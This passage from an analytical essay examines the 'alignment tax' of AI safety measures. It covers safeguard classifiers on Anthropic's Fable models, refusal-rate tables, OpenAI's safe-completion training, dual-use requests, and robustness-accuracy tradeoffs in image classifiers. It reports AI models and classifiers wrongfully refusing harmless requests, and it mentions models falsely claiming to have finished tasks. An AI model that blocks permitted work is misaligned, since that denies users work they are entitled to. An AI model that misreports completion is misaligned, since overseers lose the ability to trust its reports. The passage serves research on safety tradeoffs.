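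Even with its safeguards on, Fable 5.1 scored higher than Opus 5 (52.3%) and Fable 5 (42.0%). A customer choosing among the public models therefore lost no performance on this test by picking Fable 5.1, although Mythos would have done better.

In cybersecurity itself, the loss is much larger. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the two 5.1 models reports that the safeguards fired consistently in all its cyber capability tests. On those tests, Fable 5.1 performs almost exactly like Opus 4.8, so its users get almost none of the newer model's advantage.

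Scores also depend on how testers count tasks in which safeguards intervene. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, Anthropic gave Fable 5.1 a zero for every such task. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* describes how outside testers handled the earlier Fable 5. Artificial Analysis found that Opus 4.8 took over from Fable 5 on about 8% of the tasks in its index, mostly science questions. Artificial Analysis counted those replacement answers. Vals AI published one set of scores that included the replacement answers and another that treated every refusal as a failure.

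The newest pair, released in November, again differs only in its safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) and Mowshowitz's commentary on the system card, *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026). The Japanese outlet 日本時事新聞 (2026), in *米アンソロピック、最上位AI「Fable 5.2」公開*, printed a table of scores measured with the safeguards on, but the table omits Mythos 5.2 and so provides no new measurement of the tax. Fable's score on FrontierSWE v2, another programming test, rose from 56.3% to 69.9% between versions 5.1 and 5.2, but both the model and its safeguards had changed.

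### What a separate classifier costs

Fable's extra safeguards are classifiers, separate programs that determine whether a conversation is blocked. They don't change the main model's weights, so they can't cause the forgetting that safety training sometimes does. Their alignment tax is extra computation and false alarms. Both versions have also had ordinary safety training, so comparing them doesn't measure the tax from that training.

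In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Sharma, Tong and colleagues at Anthropic found that their classifiers, which checked prompts and answers, added 23.7% to the computation needed to run the model and raised refusals in ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points. By Leike's conversion, the added computation is a tax of nearly 24% even if no test score falls.

A two-stage design takes far less computation. In Fable 5.1, Anthropic screens all traffic for cyber misuse with a probe, a small classifier that reads the main model's internal representation. The main model has already computed that representation, so the probe adds little work. Only the conversations it flags go to a second language model for a closer look, so only those are delayed. If the second model needs a quarter of the main model's computation and the probe flags 4% of traffic, the average overhead is about 1%. Cunningham,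 Wei and colleagues at Anthropic reported in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) that a system of this type used a fortieth of the computation needed to run their full classifier on everything, and refused 0.05% of real traffic.

Those small rates matter because harmful requests are rare. Suppose one message in 10,000 is harmful and a classifier catches 99% of those. If it also flags 0.38% of harmless messages, it blocks about 38 harmless messages for every harmful one, compared with about five if it flags 0.05%.

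The accuracy lost to a false alarm depends on how the system handles the flagged question. If the main model would answer 80% of the wrongly flagged questions correctly, refusing them loses 80 percentage points of accuracy on those questions, while passing them to an older model that gets 60% right loses 20.

Anthropic has cut the number of interventions quickly. At the launch of Fable 5 in June, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) put them at under 5% of sessions on average and admitted that some would catch harmless requests. Anthropic had tuned the safeguards conservatively so that it could release the model quickly. The later changes were:

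- In August, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reported about 85% fewer biology interventions, with the clearest improvement in everyday health and educational questions.
- In September, Anthropic told users of its programming tool to expect about 60% fewer cyber interventions per session with Fable 5.1.
- In November, early tests of Fable 5.2 showed about 55% fewer interventions than with 5.1, according to 日本時事新聞, with a drop of about 60% in cybersecurity and 40% in biology.

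The August cut is good evidence that the learner caused most of the earlier loss in biology. Research questions still went to an Opus model, so the classifier had mainly become better at distinguishing patients' questions from researchers'. The September cut is harder to interpret because it came partly from a decision to let Fable 5.1 look for software vulnerabilities, which earlier safeguards had blocked. That decision loosened the requirement, which would have reduced interventions even with the old classifier.

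### Wrongful refusals by the model itself

The main model can also refuse a harmless request without a classifier. Anthropic tested this without the public product's classifiers, using harmful and harmless prompts in 16 policy areas and seven languages. The table compares the bare models with the same models on claude.ai, where a system prompt adds standing instructions, some about safety.

| Model | Safe answers to harmful prompts, bare | Harmless prompts refused, bare | Safe answers, claude.ai | Harmless prompts refused, claude.ai |
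|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 94.67% | 0% | 99.53% | 0.34% |
| Fable 5 | 96.94% | 0.01% | 99.54% | 0.59% |
| Opus 5 | 96.34% | 0.09% | 98.54% | 0.47% |
| Sonnet 5 | 96.67% | 0.59% | 99.20% | 1.54% |

For Fable 5.1, the system prompt raised the share of safe answers by nearly 5 points and the share of wrongful refusals by a third of a point. The weights were the same in both tests, so this is a real tradeoff for that model, though a favorable one. On the website, Fable 5.1 gave more safe answers than Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 and refused fewer harmless prompts, so at least some of those two models' wrongful refusals were avoidable.

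In programming, reducing one kind of error has sometimes increased the other. Anthropic found that Sonnet 5 refused malicious cyber requests much more reliably than its predecessor, Sonnet 4.6, but also refused more harmless ones.

Users can still have harmless requests blocked when a model's wrongful refusal rate is zero. Without its classifiers, Fable 5.1 refused none of the harmless test prompts, but Anthropic expected the public version's classifiers to keep blocking some harmless work "out of an abundance of caution". These classifiers blocked more defensive programming than the safeguards on Opus 5 did. Comparing models by the refusal table alone would miss the part of the alignment tax that has moved into the classifiers.

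### Judging the answer instead of the topic

OpenAI changed how its models handle risky questions when it released GPT-5 in August 2025. Its earlier models had learned to judge the request and then either comply fully or refuse. Under the new method, safe completions, training judges the content of the answer. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues at OpenAI describe it in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025). One score, s, rates the answer's safety and another, h, its helpfulness, and the reward is their product:

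$$r = h \cdot s.$$

Suppose a chemistry student asks why a certain mixture is explosive. A full recipe might have h = 1 and s = 0, which earns 0. A bare refusal might have h = 0.1 and s = 1, which earns 0.1. A general explanation without quantities might have h = 0.6 and s = 1, which earns 0.6. Training therefore favours the explanation.

The OpenAI researchers compared GPT-5 with o3, an earlier reasoning model trained to refuse. They also ran controlled experiments comparing refusal training with safe-completion training, which are stronger evidence because GPT-5 differs from o3 in many other ways. In both comparisons, safe-completion training made answers safer, especially to dual-use questions, whose answers can serve legitimate or harmful purposes. The remaining unsafe answers were less severe, and helpfulness rose substantially. If the requirement is that answers should not enable harm,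 refusal training reduced helpfulness more than was needed to meet it.

Partial answers can also be graded unsafe. The bare Fable 5.1 gave fewer safe answers than recent Claude models, mainly because of questions about illegal drugs. Anthropic found that it tended to refuse the explicit request but then give related practical detail as part of harm-reduction advice. Many of these answers discouraged drug use, and the grading was deliberately strict. A drug counsellor might have approved of some of them, so the measured rate depends partly on what the developer counts as safe.

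### Two users with the same message

Some dual-use requests impose a loss on every possible model. Suppose a hospital's security engineer and a thief send the same question about a software flaw. If everything else the model receives is also the same, it has the same probability of giving any particular answer to either person, and a wider network or a better optimizer can't change that.

The size of the loss depends on who is asking. Suppose 100 people send the same message, 95 for legitimate reasons and 5 to do harm. Each full answer to a legitimate user is worth 1 point, and the developer will accept at most one full answer to a malicious user on average. A model that can only comply or refuse can then comply at most 20% of the time, so it scores 19 points instead of the 95 it could score without the limit.

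Now add a partial answer, worth 0.6 points to a legitimate user and useless to a malicious one. The best policy gives the full answer 20% of the time and the partial answer otherwise:

$$95 \times (0.2 \times 1 + 0.8 \times 0.6) = 64.6.$$

Like the delivery robot's detour, the partial answer was always available, but a model trained only to comply or refuse never gives it. Such a model loses 76 points, of which 45.6 are due to the learner. The other 30.4 are due to the task, and no model given only the message can recover them.

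The argument applies only when the whole input is identical, including earlier messages and any instructions from the company running the service. Real requests often contain clues about the user's intent. Anthropic lets Fable 5.1 search for vulnerabilities in source code, which programmers write, but not in compiled programs, which computers run. Defenders usually have the source code of what they protect, while attackers often don't. Having the source code is harder to fake than a stated purpose, which a thief can copy word for word from an engineer. Judging people by this clue still gets some of them wrong, and Anthropic acknowledges that there are innocent reasons to examine a compiled program.

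### Checking who is asking

An identity check gives the system information that the message lacks. If i is the result of the check, the model or the service around it can use a policy π(a|m,i), which depends on both the message m and i. The best such policy is at least as good as the best one without the check, because the system can ignore i.

In the example, suppose 60 of the 95 legitimate users prove who they are and none of the malicious ones passes. The 60 get full answers, and the other 40 people get the same mixture as before. The total is then 60 + 35 × 0.68 = 83.8 points, and the task's part of the tax drops from 30.4 to 11.2. The check doesn't have to be perfect. If one malicious user passes, that person uses up the whole allowance for harm, so everyone without verification gets the partial answer, but the total is still 81. If the developer had allowed no harmful answers, one such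 mistake would break the rule.

The improvement comes from a change in the task rather than a better network. For example, Anthropic runs one Mythos access program for cybersecurity and one for the life sciences, and each relaxes the safeguards only in its own field.

Access tiers still restrict legitimate users who can't get verified, such as hobbyists or researchers without an institution. At launch, Mythos 5.1 was available only to certain organizations in the United States. Vetting also takes staff time and makes users wait. Leike would count these burdens as development and deployment taxes, but no benchmark measures them.

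### Does the adoption of RLHF show a negative tax?

*The case for a negative alignment tax* argues that at least one alignment technique, RLHF, must have a negative tax. AI companies compete hard, and almost all of them have chosen to use RLHF or something descended from it. By this argument, if RLHF made products worse, some company would have gained customers by skipping it.

The objection is that RLHF's popularity doesn't show how much usefulness, if any, a model loses by refusing some requests. RLHF also teaches models to follow instructions and answer in a useful format. Customers value both, and companies would adopt RLHF for them even if the refusals made their models less useful.

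Adoption is also a poor guide to the size of the alignment tax, because companies adopt safeguards that they know will make their models less useful. Anthropic put conservative classifiers on Fable 5 while acknowledging that they would catch harmless requests. A company may accept a positive tax because it fears misuse, legal liability or damage to its reputation.

The argument does hold for safety properties that customers want for their own sake. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 is less likely than earlier models to ignore explicit constraints or falsely claim that it has finished a task. A company that sells a programming assistant has a commercial reason to train against both. Refusing a paying customer's request is different because it mostly benefits other people.

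A fairer test would compare a finished model with one that had the same helpfulness training but no refusal training. Anthropic makes "helpful-only" versions of its models, without safeguards, and uses them in risk assessments. If a helpful-only model and its finished counterpart were otherwise trained alike, comparing their scores on ordinary mathematics and programming tests would measure the alignment tax of safety training better than counting the companies that use RLHF.

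## What would show a tradeoff to be fundamental

To show that a tradeoff is fundamental, one has to show that every possible learner with the same requirement and the same information loses performance, including learners that nobody has built yet. Comparing a finished model with its helpful-only version would show how much safety training reduces performance today, but not whether a better learner could avoid the loss.

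### What each kind of evidence demands

The most direct evidence comes from computing the exact optimum with and without the budget, as a linear program can do for a small CMDP.

A proved upper bound can replace the exact solution. If no safe policy can earn more than U, and some unsafe policy π has already earned $J_R(\pi)$, then

$$F(\infty) - F(d) \ge J_R(\pi) - U.$$

Suppose a racing car that skids has earned 800, and a calculation from physics shows that no car can earn more than 780 without skidding. The task then imposes a tax of at least 20. The proof has to cover every learner with the same information, as the argument about identical dual-use requests does. Penalties can give such a bound in a CMDP, because D(λ) is never lower than F(d), but only if someone solves the penalized problem perfectly. An ordinary learner may score below D(λ) on that problem, so its score isn't a reliable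 upper bound on F(d).

Other evidence is weaker. If very different learners converge on the same frontier, the tradeoff may be fundamental, but the learners have to differ in network, data, algorithm and form of constraint. Otherwise, a shared weakness could explain the match. A shared weakness could also explain a loss that levels off as models grow, as in the test Young proposes.

Researchers can also keep the learner and change the task. If relaxing one part of the requirement removes the loss, that part contributed to it. But an easier task usually shrinks the learner's gap too. For example, removing the pillars from a warehouse would help a robot that steers badly, even if a robot that steers well would have lost nothing by avoiding them.

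### One counterexample is enough

A supposed frontier is a claim that no policy can do better, so a single policy that does better refutes it, but failing to find one does not prove that the frontier is real. If 20 learners each lose at least 5 points and another loses only 2 at the same level of safety, at least 3 points of each earlier loss were avoidable. The remaining 2 may or may not be avoidable. For the comparison to be fair, the new learner must meet the same safety requirement with the same information, and its advantage must be larger than chance could explain.

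Researchers who study image classifiers have argued about a very similar tradeoff since 2018. An attacker can often make a network mislabel a photograph by changing each pixel so slightly that people barely notice. Standard accuracy is the share of unaltered images that a classifier labels correctly, and robust accuracy is the share of images that it still labels correctly after the worst change of at most ε per pixel. The usual defence, adversarial training, searches for damaging changes during training and teaches the network to label the altered images correctly, but it usually lowers standard accuracy. Robustness is the safety requirement in this case, and the lost standard accuracy is the alignment tax.

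### A task that forces a tradeoff

In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018), Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues built a task in which this loss is unavoidable. Each example has a label y that is +1 or −1 with equal chance. It also has one strong clue that equals y with probability p = 0.95, and d weak clues that follow a normal distribution with mean ηy and variance 1. With d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, a single weak clue predicts the label barely better than chance. But the average of all the weak clues has a mean of 0.03y and a standard deviation of 0.01, so its sign matches y more than 99% of the time.

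Suppose an attacker can move every clue by up to ε = 0.06. Moving each weak clue by 0.06 against the label changes its mean from 0.03y to −0.03y, which is the mean it would have under the other label. The strong clue is either +1 or −1, so a change of 0.06 hardly affects it.

Consider an input whose strong clue is +1 but whose weak clues point to −1. In unaltered data, this is nearly always a −1 example with a misleading strong clue, so an accurate classifier should answer −1. Under attack, 95% of the +1 examples look like this, and the right answer is +1. The classifier can't tell the two cases apart. Only 5% of unaltered −1 examples have a misleading strong clue, so each point of standard accuracy that the classifier gives up gains at most 95/5 = 19 points of robust accuracy:

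$$\text{robust accuracy} \le \frac{p}{1-p}\,(1 - \text{standard accuracy}).$$

A classifier with 99% standard accuracy can have at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% standard accuracy can have at most 76%. A classifier that uses only the strong clue gets 95% on both. The theorem holds for every classifier, no matter how much data it is trained on.

### A loss that comes from simple classifiers

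A small change to the task makes the loss avoidable. *Adversarial Robustness May Be at Odds With Simplicity* (Nakkiran, 2019) uses clues that are always +1 or −1 and match the label 51% of the time. A linear classifier multiplies each clue by a weight, adds the results and checks the sign. With 100,000 clues and every weight set to 1, the sum averages 2,000 in the direction of the correct label, with a standard deviation of about 316, so the classifier is almost always right. But an attacker who can move each clue by 0.5 can shift the sum by 50,000.

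Nakkiran proved that no linear classifier is safe from this attack, and that among those that add up some of the clues, the more accurate ones are less robust. Rounding each clue to +1 or −1 before adding them undoes the attack completely. The whole loss therefore comes from using only linear classifiers, although someone who tested only those would have found the same limit in all of them.

Another of Nakkiran's examples is harder to attribute to either the task or the learner. The input contains a puzzle and a faint copy of the answer. An ordinary classifier reads the faint copy, but an attacker can erase it, so a robust classifier has to solve the puzzle. The time this takes grows exponentially with the puzzle's length. Since F(d) covers every conceivable policy, including those too slow to run, the loss counts as the learner's by definition, even though no practical learner could avoid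 it. Anyone who claims that a tradeoff is fundamental should therefore specify whether they mean for all policies or only for those that a computer can run in a reasonable time.

### The distance between real images

In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) tested whether real images resemble the task that Tsipras and colleagues built. They defined the distance between two images as the largest difference in any pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1. Classes are r-separated if images from different classes are always at least 2r apart.

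| Dataset | Usual attack size ε | Smallest distance between classes, training images | Smallest distance between classes, test to training images |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.812 |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.220 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.110 |
| Restricted ImageNet (larger photographs) | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.224 |

(The figures leave out a handful of duplicated or very noisy images.)

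If classes are r-separated, meaning at least 2r apart, a classifier that picks the nearest class is perfectly accurate and withstands any change smaller than r. Such a change leaves an image less than r from its own class and more than r from every other. In CIFAR-10, r is 0.106, more than three times the usual attack size. Yang and colleagues therefore conclude that the tradeoff in image classification is "not intrinsic". The task that Tsipras and colleagues built is not r-separated, because its normal distributions overlap.

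This conclusion assumes that finite samples represent all possible images, as Yang and colleagues acknowledge. That is a bigger assumption than it seems, because random points in a high-dimensional space are nearly always far apart, even when their classes overlap. In the constructed task with 10,000 weak clues, the chance that two examples with different labels differ by less than 3 in every clue is below one in 10^100. Any realistic sample would therefore look separated by at least 50 times the attack size of 0.06, so the task would easily pass the separation test even though its tradeoff is proved.

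The training experiments by Yang and colleagues are better evidence. They took a robust training method called TRADES and added dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training to reduce overfitting. On SVHN, standard accuracy rose from 91.9% to 94.1% and robust accuracy from 54.4% to 62.4%. An ordinary network with dropout reached 96.7% standard accuracy, so robust training still lowered standard accuracy by 2.6 points.

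### Extra data

A learner can also lose accuracy because it has too little data. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues, 2020) shows that this can happen even when a perfect predictor exists and every training example is correct. Suppose a learner estimates two weights whose true values are 4 and 0, and always picks the smallest weights that fit its data. With no relevant data, it picks 0 and 0. An extra example shows that the weights add up to 4, so it picks 2 and 2. The squared errors in the weights change from 16 and 0 to 4 and 4. If the second input varies much more than the first in the test data, the test error rises. Another example that separated the two weights would remove the error.

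On CIFAR-10, Raghunathan and colleagues tested the effect of extra training data. They used an ordinary model to label 500,000 additional images, then trained the same type of network with and without them.

| Training | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2% | 0.8% |
| Ordinary, extra images | 96.4% | 0.3% |
| Adversarial | 87.3% | 45.8% |
| Adversarial, extra images | 91.8% | 58.5% |

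The extra images cut the loss of standard accuracy from 7.9 to 4.6 points while robustness rose by almost 13 points, so the result without them was well short of the task frontier. The loss also shrank with more labelled images, and Raghunathan and colleagues suggest that it could disappear with unlimited data.

More data can't always remove the tradeoff between robustness and standard accuracy. *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) proves this using a family of artificial tasks with a parameter r. With unlimited data, robust training loses no standard accuracy if r is 1, but it loses a fixed amount if r is 2 or more.

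### Attacks that change what people see

Raghunathan and colleagues also argue that people are already robust and accurate, because attackers choose changes too small for people to notice. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, tested this on CIFAR-10. They trained networks of many sizes on up to 100 million synthetic images and fitted curves to the results. The curves level off at about 90% robust accuracy, and the best network they trained reached 73.7%.

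This network got 2,629 of the 10,000 attacked images wrong, and three members of the team then labelled those images. Assuming people would have labelled the other 7,371 correctly, their average accuracy on all the attacked images was 90.5%, close to the predicted limit. Using these labels and some from GPT-4, the team judged 727 images invalid because the object was no longer recognizable or had come to look like something else. Without the invalid images, accuracy rose to 79.5% for the network and 96.5% for people.

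The levelling-off and the change to the test both suggest that part of the limit comes from the requirement, under which the old label counts as correct even when the picture no longer shows that object. But the human study was small, and its participants were the researchers. The attacks also targeted the network, so people might do worse against attacks aimed at them.

*A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) describes a similar effect in a lecture audience at EPFL, a Swiss university. When given only a few labels to choose from, people picked the one the attacker intended. But ambiguity doesn't explain every failure. In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025), people stayed above 93% accuracy on images altered by geometric masks, while most of the networks often did much worse.

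### The dispute in 2026

*Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018) fitted a single curve to 18 classifiers for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. By its formula, raising accuracy from 70% to 80% halves the change an attacker must make to an image to fool the classifier, from about 0.033 to 0.016. But developers had trained those classifiers for accuracy alone, so the curve doesn't establish that they had converged on a frontier, the greatest robustness possible at each level of accuracy.

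In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) used four adversarially trained ImageNet classifiers, and the more accurate ones were also more robust. Standard accuracy ranged from 71.0% to 79.7%, and robust accuracy from 42.2% to 62.3%. These networks probably still have room for improvement. Reznik and colleagues generated images on which pairs of the four disagreed, then tested 17 other robust networks on them. The networks agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time on average, while people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time.

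Nearly all robust classifiers still lose standard accuracy. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 of them with ordinary classifiers. When both had the same architecture, the average loss was 7.9 points on CIFAR-10 at the usual attack size, 14.0 on CIFAR-100 and 8.5 on ImageNet. One robust ImageNet model beat its ordinary counterpart by 0.4 points, but many of the ordinary models' scores came from older training recipes. The most robust CIFAR-10 model had 93.6% standard accuracy and 75.3% robust accuracy, well beyond the best results Raghunathan and colleagues reported in 2020. Eight years of attempts have moved the achieved frontier a long way, and we can't tell from the remaining loss where the task frontier is.

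Theorems have not settled the matter either. *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors* (2024) proves that requiring robustness increases the Bayes error, which even the best possible classifier makes because some inputs could belong to more than one class. It also calculates upper limits on robust accuracy for common datasets. *How Does Bayes Error Limit Probabilistic Robust Accuracy* (2024) explains that the error increases because the classifier has to give one answer throughout a neighbourhood, even where another class is more likely. The accuracy limits apply to every learner, but they depend on the distribution of the data, which researchers can only estimate for photographs. Yang and colleagues cite other estimates that put the unavoidable robust error at zero for typical attacks.

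In *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training*, Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026) consider a learner that can choose any classifier. They prove that robustness then moves the boundary between two classes by at most a constant times ε if the boundary is smooth, and a constant times √ε if it has corners. They describe the theorem by Tsipras and colleagues as limited to linear classifiers, although it covers all classifiers. Both theorems can be true because Morris and colleagues assume continuous class densities, and a clue with only two possible values has no continuous density.

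With finite data, their guarantee also requires more than $\varepsilon^{-1.5d}$ examples, where d is the number of input values. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so at ε = 0.031 it would require more than 10^6,900 images.

A theorem about a constructed task settles the question for a real task only if researchers check that its assumptions hold there. In this dispute, checking the assumptions has been harder than proving the theorem. The same applies to the alignment tax. If a proof showed that safety reduces mathematical skill because the two overlap inside a network, researchers would still need evidence that every network for that task must have the same overlap.

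### An experiment for constrained reinforcement learning

A decisive experiment needs a task that is small enough to solve exactly but large enough to be hard for a network. One example is a warehouse of 12 by 12 squares with a fixed goal, a robot and a pedestrian who wanders at random. The robot earns reward for deliveries and incurs a cost whenever it is next to the pedestrian. The task has 144 × 144 = 20,736 states. With five actions in each state, the linear program that solves it has about 104,000 unknowns, which standard software can handle.

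Before training anything, researchers would compute the frontier for two floor plans, both without a budget and at five budgets down to zero. One plan has a side aisle, so safe routes are almost as fast as unsafe ones. The other has a single corridor, where the robot often has to wait. The task's part of the tax is small in the first plan and large in the second, so the experiment could support either answer.

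Nine learners would each pair one of three policy classes (a table with an entry for each state, a small network or a large one) with one of three forms of constraint (a fixed penalty, an ordinary multiplier or a PID multiplier). The tenth would be a planner with a learned world model. All ten would get the same observations, budgets, practice steps and number of tuning trials, and each would run with ten random seeds.

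Because the rules are known, researchers can read the action probabilities from a finished table or network and calculate its return and cost without sampling error. Its shortfall then splits into two parts:

$$F(d) - J_R(\pi) = [F(d) - F(J_C(\pi))] + [F(J_C(\pi)) - J_R(\pi)].$$

The first bracket is the return lost by leaving some of the budget unused. It is negative for a policy that exceeds the budget, so return gained by taking extra risk isn't mistaken for skill. The second bracket is the return lost by behaving poorly at the cost the policy incurred.

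If every learner's tax is close to the computed loss, F(∞) − F(d), the task sets the tax. If taxes vary widely at the same budget and the best learners come close to the computed frontier, most of the tax above that loss comes from the learners. If all ten learners have about the same tax, but it is much larger than the computed loss, they share a weakness that comparing them with each other would not reveal.

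Researchers should also repeat the experiment on grids of 8 by 8 and 16 by 16 squares. If the learner's share grows with grid size, losses in tasks too large to solve, such as those in Safety Gym, are more likely to come from the learner.

### An experiment for language models

With language models, researchers have to work by elimination. They would need models of four widths, pretrained on the same text and with about the same number of parameters, so the narrower models would have more layers. At each width, they would apply four update rules: ordinary fine-tuning, low-rank updates, null-space projection and on-policy reinforcement learning. Each safety-trained model would have a matched control trained on harmless questions. Three seeds for each combination would make 96 runs.

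Every comparison has to use the same level of safety. Researchers could save each model at many points during training and use the first version that gives harmful answers to at most 2% of 2,000 new harmful prompts, some of them disguised. They would exclude any run that never reached this level, even if it did well at mathematics. They would test capabilities with and without worked examples, allow long answers, and count refusals separately from wrong answers.

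Deliberately introducing a loss that no model can avoid would test whether the method detects such losses. In a separate set of runs, the models would learn to refuse every question that mentions money, including 8% of the questions in one test. A model that normally answers 75% of those questions correctly would have to lose 6 points on the test, whatever its width or update rule. If the experiment didn't detect that loss, it couldn't be trusted to detect others.

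| Result at the fixed level of safety | Answer it favours |
|---|---|
| The harmless twin loses as much as the safety-trained model | The learner, because any similar training causes the loss |
| The safety-trained model loses more, but some width or update rule removes the difference | The learner |
| The difference is about the same at every width and with every update rule, on questions unrelated to the requirement | Neither yet, because the models share their pretraining data |
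| The difference occurs only on questions that the requirement covers, and disappears when researchers narrow the requirement | The task, if a proof rules out a better learner |

If the difference persisted on unrelated questions, researchers could change the pretraining data and repeat the test. They could also look for conflicts like the one between identical dual-use requests, because finding one would prove the loss unavoidable.
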